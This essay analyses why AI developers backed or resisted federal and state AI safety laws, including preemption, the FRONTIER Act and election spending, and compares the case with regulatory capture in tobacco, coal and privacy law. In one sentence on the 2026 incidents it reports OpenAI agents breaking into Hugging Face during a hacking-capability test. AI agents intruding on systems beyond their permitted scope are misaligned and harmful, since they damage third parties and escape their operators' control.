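The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed the Senate to agree. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly that the ban was too blunt. He wanted a federal transparency standard first, which could then replace state laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

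In summer 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so a law on those terms would have required almost nothing new from it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it.

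OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all lobbied earlier to limit what the AI Act would require of general-purpose models. The Act applied to companies whether or not they signed the European code, so signing did not mean that a company had wanted the Act.

New York's RAISE Act shows that industry support can come late. Trade groups that represent Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised it. Before the governor signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law. Developers that already had to comply with SB 53 had little to lose from a similar law in New York. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, the political group that OpenAI's president helped to fund, had chosen the law's author, Alex Bores, as its main target.

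### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

The Trump administration tried to curb state AI regulation without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican legislator's AI safety bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law before any court ruled.

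Only Congress could offer companies a secure national rule. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main duties for frontier developers, which include publishing safety information, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The draft also provided for independent verification organisations. In return, it would have blocked many state laws on AI development for three years.

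Few influential groups liked the exchange in the House's bipartisan draft AI bill, which would preempt state laws for three years. The White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the bill. A safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the preemption.

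Objections from the safety side were partly tactical. Leicht's *The Flood* describes an advertising campaign against Trahan by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group connected to the Public First network. The advertisements attacked preemption and did not mention the draft's safety rules. Leicht, who says he liked the draft, thinks safety groups expected a better offer later and could not accept this one without losing their allies in the labour and child safety movements. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its broad preemption would do more harm than good.

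Trahan and Obernolte then narrowed the bargain. Their FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. They introduced the bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption, and also to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Other critics of the draft became supportive, including Nat Purser, who praised the narrower preemption and the strong audits in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

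Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for the audits on 15 September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had not previously backed a federal mandate for outside review. It endorsed only parts of the bill. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have endorsed any of it. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July.

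Companies also took sides on state proposals. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the other two companies over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months. Anthropic presumably supported the proposal. If so, OpenAI supported federal audits while resisting state ones. It may have wanted a single set of rules, or it may have thought three evaluations a year were too many.

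On 29 September, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Google, Meta and xAI signed although none had publicly endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits. A company might sign such an accord to avoid a law, so the signatures are weak evidence of who wants binding rules.

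### What the election money bought

Two rival networks did most of the AI industry's political spending. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and announced $140 million in commitments. Public First was formed some months later to oppose it. Meta set up two committees of its own, which focused on state politics.

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, the network's non-profit organisation. But Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) reports that the company barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. The company therefore paid to promote regulation, while the money for candidates came from other donors and from Amodei, who gave $1 million himself.

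Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. If all of each group's money had gone to these candidates, Public First would have spent about $3.7 million per candidate and Leading the Future about $1.1 million.

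The contests in which the money might have mattered gave mixed results:

- Bores lost his Democratic primary in New York in June, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him. But Leicht points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the presumptive nominee from the start.
- Two committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in heavily Republican South Carolina, as reported in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost. Most of the money came from Leading the Future's Republican arm.
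- Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California with help from a $3 million transfer by Public First. Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, also won with the group's support.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. This claim is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's overall record unless it refers only to contested races.

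Winning candidates did not always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

The networks also became more cautious as the general election approached. Sledge (2026) tracked their spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Arab48, he found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries and about $8.5 million afterwards, and that only about 5 per cent of direct spending went to competitive general election races. His totals are far lower than the groups' own, perhaps because they end before the vote and leave out some kinds of spending. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters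 said that an AI committee's support would make them less likely to back a candidate.

Employees had some influence too. Greg Brockman backed out of his second donation to Leading the Future after what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI staff over the Bores race.

### Five explanations for who moved

On 14 September Trump asked on social media whether anyone had ever seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". According to the claim about policy design, companies might do this because they expect the rules to give them something they would not want to lose. At least four other explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

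| Explanation | Who should move | When |
|---|---|---|
| A stake in the rules | Companies that invested early in meeting them | After they invest, and more firmly once a law protects the investment |
| Safety incidents | Companies whose models caused them or could have | In the weeks after a serious incident |
| Public opinion and the election | Companies and donors most exposed to voters and customers | As polls turn, and most of all after 3 November 2026 |
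| The wish for preemption | All large developers | When states legislate, and only towards federal bills that displace state laws |
| Conviction | Particular leaders and employees, whatever their company's market position | Early and steadily, even at a cost |

A head start on compliance can't explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI asked for a way around it. Anthropic published the first safety framework and later endorsed the bill, which made frameworks compulsory, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published theirs by May 2024, more than a year before it passed. If SB 53 had given companies a stake in keeping it once it became law, some company should be defending it against federal preemption. Instead, even Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on the same subjects. This counts against a stake in SB 53 itself, but Anthropic could still have a stake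 in safety rules more broadly, since it could give up SB 53 without loss if a federal law imposed similar duties.

The incidents of 2026 help to explain OpenAI's timing. In July its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September and endorsed the federal audits six days later. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that members of Congress renewed their push for existing AI bills in the week after current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that AI threatened human existence. The attack on Hugging Face probably made OpenAI more willing to accept strict duties, but it can't have started the company's interest in a federal law, because OpenAI had published its blueprint for federal rules in early June, more than a month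 before the attack. The attack also can't explain what Anthropic did in 2025.

Voters had also turned against the industry by the autumn. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Public opinion explains the donors' behaviour better than the companies'. Leading the Future's spending fell as the general election approached, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October. Yet Google and Meta, which have billions of users between them, changed their positions least. No company is known to have endorsed a stricter bill in the month after the election, when pressure from voters should have been strongest.

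Most of the positions in the table are consistent with companies wanting federal law to preempt state law. OpenAI objected to SB 1047, arguing that safety rules should be federal, asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of compliance with its own, and published a blueprint that described preemption in more detail than safety thresholds. Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban on state laws when it came with no safety rules. The main exceptions are that OpenAI welcomed New York's law and that Anthropic opposed the ban. A wish for preemption also can't explain why OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations before release, unless it thought Congress would not grant preemption without them.

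Conviction would best explain Anthropic's positions. Amodei has long warned of catastrophe, and his company supported regulation in 2025, when the White House and most of its competitors opposed it. But Anthropic hesitated over SB 1047 and Clark criticised the RAISE Act, so its support has been less consistent than one would expect if conviction were the explanation. Musk's support for SB 1047 could also have been sincere, since he had been calling for AI regulation for years. But xAI was then well behind its rivals, so it might have benefited from a law that slowed the leaders.

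People at the same company can hold opposing convictions, as the dispute over Brockman's gifts showed. Employees' influence may grow. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and some to spend the money on AI policy. That could be a lasting source of support for safety rules, but it would not depend on how the rules were designed. Employees who fear a catastrophe would back a badly designed law as readily as a well-designed one, and they would still have money to spend on AI policy if Congress repealed it.

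Six companies are too small a sample to test five explanations against each other, especially when the incidents, the June release restrictions, the shift in opinion and the spread of state laws all came within about a year. On the evidence so far, preemption accounts for most of what OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft did. Conviction accounts for more of what Anthropic did, and the incidents account for how far OpenAI went in September. The stake explanation has the least support, partly because it has hardly been tested, since no company could have much to lose from the repeal of federal rules that did not yet exist.

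### The FRONTIER Act without its price

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill. This version would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, an approach called floor preemption. Lau and colleagues cite Politico as reporting that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

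A floor benefits a developer much less than the July version did. In the earlier example, a developer saves $15 million a year when one federal test replaces ten state tests costing $2 million each. Under a floor, it would still have to pay for the state test in every state with a stricter one. With four such states it would save $7 million, and with eight it would lose $1 million. It also couldn't rely on the number staying at four, because any state could tighten its law the following year.

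Besides preemption, the July bill offered developers some protection from sudden federal orders. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. But according to the summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other means. A developer could also demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After June 2026, that protection could be valuable, though an order that cited espionage or export control could fall outside the section's wording. If the new version keeps the section, companies that fear sudden orders still have a reason to support the bill.

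The explanations now predict different behaviour. OpenAI should withdraw its support or go quiet if it wanted the audits mainly to obtain preemption, but keep backing them if the July incident persuaded it that they were necessary. If Anthropic is acting from conviction, it should accept a floor even though its own draft would override some state laws. Commercial evaluators should welcome the new version because stricter state audits would bring them more work.

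The test is imperfect because Trahan is adding duties while reducing preemption, and a company that turned against the bill could be objecting to either change. The amendments a company requests would be better evidence of its motives than whether it supports the bill. Accepting the new audits but asking for the bill to displace state ones would show that a developer cared about preemption, while a developer that wanted weaker audits under any form of preemption had probably never much liked the duties.

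As far as press coverage to early December shows, no frontier developer had taken a public position on the floor, and the companies have had little reason to do so thus far. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text. According to Politico, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Trahan will then have to introduce a new bill.

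At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, president of the companies' trade group CCIA, said that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonised approach, and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. A federal floor would not harmonise the rules as long as some states wanted stricter ones. On audits, he said that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that neither of the other two speakers, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

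The industry has some leverage over the bill's terms because Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, and Trump could still veto the result. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made a similar point about the Senate after the election. A federal floor, which states could exceed, may satisfy the safety groups, labour unions and state lawmakers who rejected the June draft, but it removes AI companies' main reason to help Trahan find those four Republicans. If she has to restore broader preemption to get the votes, the companies that endorse the bill only then will have shown that their support depended on preemption.

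## Company backing and regulatory capture

If Trahan restores broad preemption to win companies' support, critics will probably call her bill regulatory capture. They could be right, but the companies' support would not prove it. Drug makers defended the FDA's authority to approve medicines, and that authority also protects patients. An observer has to look at what a regime's rules do and how companies shaped them to tell whether the regime they are defending still reduces risk.

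### What counts as capture

Discussions of capture usually start with George Stigler's 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected powerful industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because new companies would enter the market and take a share of the cash.

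George Stigler tested his theory of economic regulation on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, and states where the average rail journey was short had stricter limits. States where farmers owned many trucks had looser ones. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

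According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" when he treats regulatory capture as the general rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder reading by the economist Sam Peltzman. The 2010 American banking reforms were meant to make banks safer, but complying was so expensive that many small banks left the market. A rule can therefore improve safety and still favour large companies.

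*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) counts a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a good audit law that a developer persuades Congress to pass is not capture, and neither is a useless one that Congress passes without industry influence. However, a developer that blocks a good law may have captured policy, because the definition covers missing rules as well as bad ones.

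Both parts of the definition are hard to apply. People disagree about the public interest, and nobody can observe the law that would have passed without the companies' influence. The narrower test in the fifth step of the claim about policy design is whether the regime still reduces severe harm from AI. A regime could pass that test and still give three companies an unfair hold on the market.

### How companies influence AI policy

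Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. These were the channels of influence that the experts raised most often:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company's own safety policy becomes the starting point for regulation |
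| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A developer withholds details of its training data |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said developers weren't yet trying to do this because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is weaker now that leading developers compete hard for paying customers.

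A former congressional staffer said large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing more while their competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 partly fits this, since it made the safety frameworks of 2023 compulsory, but it also let the state fine developers that ignored their own frameworks. Whether SB 53 is a case of capture depends on whether California would otherwise have passed a stricter law. The governor had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, after OpenAI opposed it and Google and Meta raised objections. If SB 1047 was a good bill and their lobbying caused the veto, the veto is more plausibly a case of capture than SB 53 is.

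### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why companies sometimes want costly rules. His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

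Yandle's later *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argues that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it. The Baptists supply a public reason for the rule and the bootleggers supply money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. But bootleggers support particular details of a rule and may not care about the principle behind it. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. An AI developer might similarly support a ban on selling untested models but oppose limits on using them inside the company.

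A partnership between companies and advocacy groups can badly weaken a rule, as happened when Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. Power companies could cut sulphur pollution by burning cleaner coal from the western states or by fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Congress required scrubbers at all new coal plants, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal were delighted because plants now had little reason to avoid their coal, and most environmental groups celebrated the requirement too.

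Such a rule can be wasteful. Suppose a plant emits 100 units of sulphur. A scrubber costs $60 million a year and removes 85 units, while cleaner coal costs an extra $20 million and removes 75. For the price of one scrubber, power companies could switch three plants to cleaner coal and remove 225 units.

The same kind of partnership did less to undermine protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. Restrictions kept loggers out of more than five million acres of federal forest, which drove up the price of timber. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81 per cent higher than a year before. The restrictions on federal land that raised Weyerhaeuser's profits also protected the owls, whereas the coal producers profited from a scrubber requirement that wasn't needed for clean air.

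Yandle suggests looking for rules that specify equipment instead of results, and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing companies. In an AI law, the equivalents would be a clause that named one company's testing method or a clause that exempted models already on sale. He also expects such partnerships to break up when technology changes. AT&T, for example, benefited from a protected telephone monopoly until satellites and computers created better opportunities in markets that regulation kept it out of.

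### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17 and the House passed it 307 to 97, according to CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, lobbied for it, as Higgins (2009) reported in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*. Lorillard, the third largest, opposed it, according to CBS News.

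Philip Morris had been preparing for regulation for at least a decade. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes an internal presentation from 1999, when the industry was fighting the FDA in court. The presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on open questions about less harmful products. Philip Morris told legislators in a letter that regulation could bring stability and predictability.

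Competitors suspected another motive and called the proposal the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. An analyst told Oneindia (2007) that the maker of Camel did not want to "be stuck at 10 per cent market share". A famous brand can survive limits on advertising more easily than a small one that needs to attract smokers. Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, a critical commentary, reports that tobacco companies had spent $155 million on lobbying since 2003, including $83 million by Philip Morris's parent company.

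*Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* explains that the law let the FDA limit harmful substances in smoke, ban most flavourings, and make companies disclose their products' contents and their research on health effects. The law also stopped companies from describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild". The FDA had none of these powers before 2009 because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority over tobacco.

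Congress also limited the agency in ways that protected existing cigarette makers. The FDA could not reduce nicotine to zero, and the ban on flavourings exempted menthol. Landman objected in *Is the FDA Tobacco Bill the "Altria Earnings Protection Act"?* that the agency could never ban cigarettes. But a new product had to be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". That test could keep out dangerous products, but also safer ones whose makers couldn't afford the studies.

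*Compromise or Capitulation?* adds that the law stopped states from setting most product standards. States had previously required cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked federal action. The FDA also had to consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled cigarettes, which gave companies grounds to sue.

*Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts how cigarette makers defeated the FDA's first picture warnings in court in 2012 and, by the end of 2022, had delayed the next set. Philip Morris had supported the FDA's authority but did not accept every use of it. The company stayed out of the first case, but in 2015 it joined competitors in suing the FDA over a requirement to get approval for certain label changes.

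The tobacco law as a whole is hard to call regulatory capture, because it gave the FDA new powers. The term may better describe some of its clauses, particularly the promise never to ban cigarettes and the limits on state standards, but that would require evidence that Philip Morris's influence put them there. Companies that oppose a law can also weaken it, and the menthol exemption may owe more to other companies such as Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand.

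Health groups that supported the bill reviewed it again after Philip Morris endorsed it, then decided to judge it by whether it would save lives. AI safety groups could likewise treat a developer's endorsement of a bill as a reason to reread it.

### A privacy law that favoured large companies

A rule can help market leaders even if they did not ask for it. Large American technology companies lobbied to weaken the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data, before it took effect in May 2018.

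Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. These overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration stayed higher in advertising, where regulators paid most attention.

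*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Chinchih Chen, Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente, covers companies in 61 countries. At companies that sold to European consumers, profits fell by 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent on average, compared with less exposed companies. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

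These results do not show capture, because the leaders had not sought the rule, and they do not show that the leaders had an interest in keeping it. Suppose websites have 100 contracts with suppliers, 40 of them with the leading supplier. A new rule cuts the total to 85 and the leader's contracts to 38. The leader's market share rises from 40 to about 45 per cent, but it has two fewer contracts. Unless it can charge more, it would still prefer repeal.

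An AI safety law could have a similar effect on competition even if every large developer opposed it. A legislature that cares about small developers therefore has to check who can afford to comply, regardless of how large companies lobby.

### Disputes over AI safety rules

Critics of AI companies disagree about whether safety work is a way to avoid regulation or a way to obtain it. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety tools can help companies avoid binding rules. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but when legislators propose making those promises compulsory, the same companies say the science is too immature. The companies then help fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge argue that judging the tests purely as safety tools misses their other effects, but they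 do not claim that the tests are useless.

The argument fits some of what companies did in 2024 better than what they did in 2026. Anthropic has since drafted a bill that requires outside evaluations, and OpenAI has endorsed compulsory audits. But some still argue that the science is immature. Matt Schruers said in December that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, which may be good technical advice but also gave Congress a reason to wait.

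The R Street Institute, which fears too much regulation, argues that sincere safety groups lend respectability to large developers' support for rules that burden smaller rivals. Fierce competition has given the developers a motive. R Street reports that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and that the technical lead had moved among five or six companies.

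R Street's preferred alternative is private governance, in which competing organisations write and enforce standards. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private companies that provide trustworthy information. Their record before 2008 weakens this argument, though R Street could reply that government recognition had protected the big agencies from competition. Still, borrowers chose and paid the agencies, and a purely private market would not necessarily change that.

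The lobbying record supports the fear that companies will seek weak rules more than the fear that they will seek strict ones to keep out competitors. Google and Meta have large market positions to protect, yet both backed a proposal to ban state AI laws without adding federal safety duties, and neither is known to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act. R Street's warning may become more relevant once a licence or an approved list exists, because companies will then have a privilege to defend.

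On 16 September 2026, the day after OpenAI endorsed the federal audits, 20 organisations sent Senate leaders a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The organisations asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, to make independent audits compulsory, and to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and organisations that focus on AI risk, but no frontier developers.

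Government standards would address Yew and Judge's complaint that companies shape the tests, but only if officials had enough expertise. An official who depends on developers for every measurement could unknowingly write a standard that suits them. R Street thinks the same proposal would create another regulator for large companies to influence. Legislators can reduce both dangers through the details of the law, but most of these changes would lose them some company support.

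### Safeguards and what they cost

Independent funding would probably lose the least industry support. The tobacco law funds the FDA's tobacco work with fees that the agency divides among manufacturers largely by market share. The law fixes the total, so the agency doesn't have to renegotiate its budget with the industry every five years, as it does with drug makers. Philip Morris supported the law even though the company would pay more than any competitor. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue on AI developers with combined annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year. It could pay for government testers and for evaluators that the government assigns, as in the Gujarat experiment. Opposition would come mainly from developers that want to choose their own evaluator and from evaluators that are good at winning clients. Wei and colleagues also recommend research funding independent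 of industry, which would give officials someone else to consult.

Public standard-setting costs developers more because they can no longer count on the law matching what they already do. If a company spent $40 million on its own tests and the agency chose different ones, it might have to spend the money again. An agency can keep some of that company's support by setting the result a test must achieve and accepting any method that achieves it. This would also remove one of Yandle's warning signs. Evaluators that own a popular test would object, since competitors could replace it. The agency would need its own experts to judge unfamiliar methods. Wei and colleagues also suggest giving groups outside the industry access before anyone drafts the rules.

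Size thresholds protect small developers from costs that they can't spread over many customers, and also attract political support. Stigler found that when the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. Large AI developers, however, would lose any compliance cost advantage they had over start-ups, and might complain that exempt competitors were taking risks that large developers could not. Companies would also lobby over where to set the thresholds. Experts told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act. A law could exempt small developers from annual audits but still require a test of any model that showed a dangerous ability, though this would lose some of the start-ups' support.

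Under scheduled tightening, an agency might have to review its standard every two years and make it stricter unless it published reasons not to. To stop a stricter standard, opponents would have to win a decision at each review instead of merely preventing one. Developers with the best safety methods might welcome this, because each new standard could restore their lead over competitors who had been catching up. Slower developers would have a new reason to oppose the regime at each review. If four of five developers comfortably met the first standard but only two expected to meet the next, the regime could lose half of its satisfied companies just before the review.

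Open entry is likely to reduce company support more than other safeguards against capture. It means that the government publishes its criteria, approves every company that meets them, and doesn't exempt existing companies or models. Licence holders would then lose one of their most durable reasons to defend the regime, which is the extra profit they make while a licence keeps out new competitors. But a developer that backs a statutory review because it replaces surprise government orders would still benefit no matter how many competitors also passed, as long as it still had reason to fear such orders.
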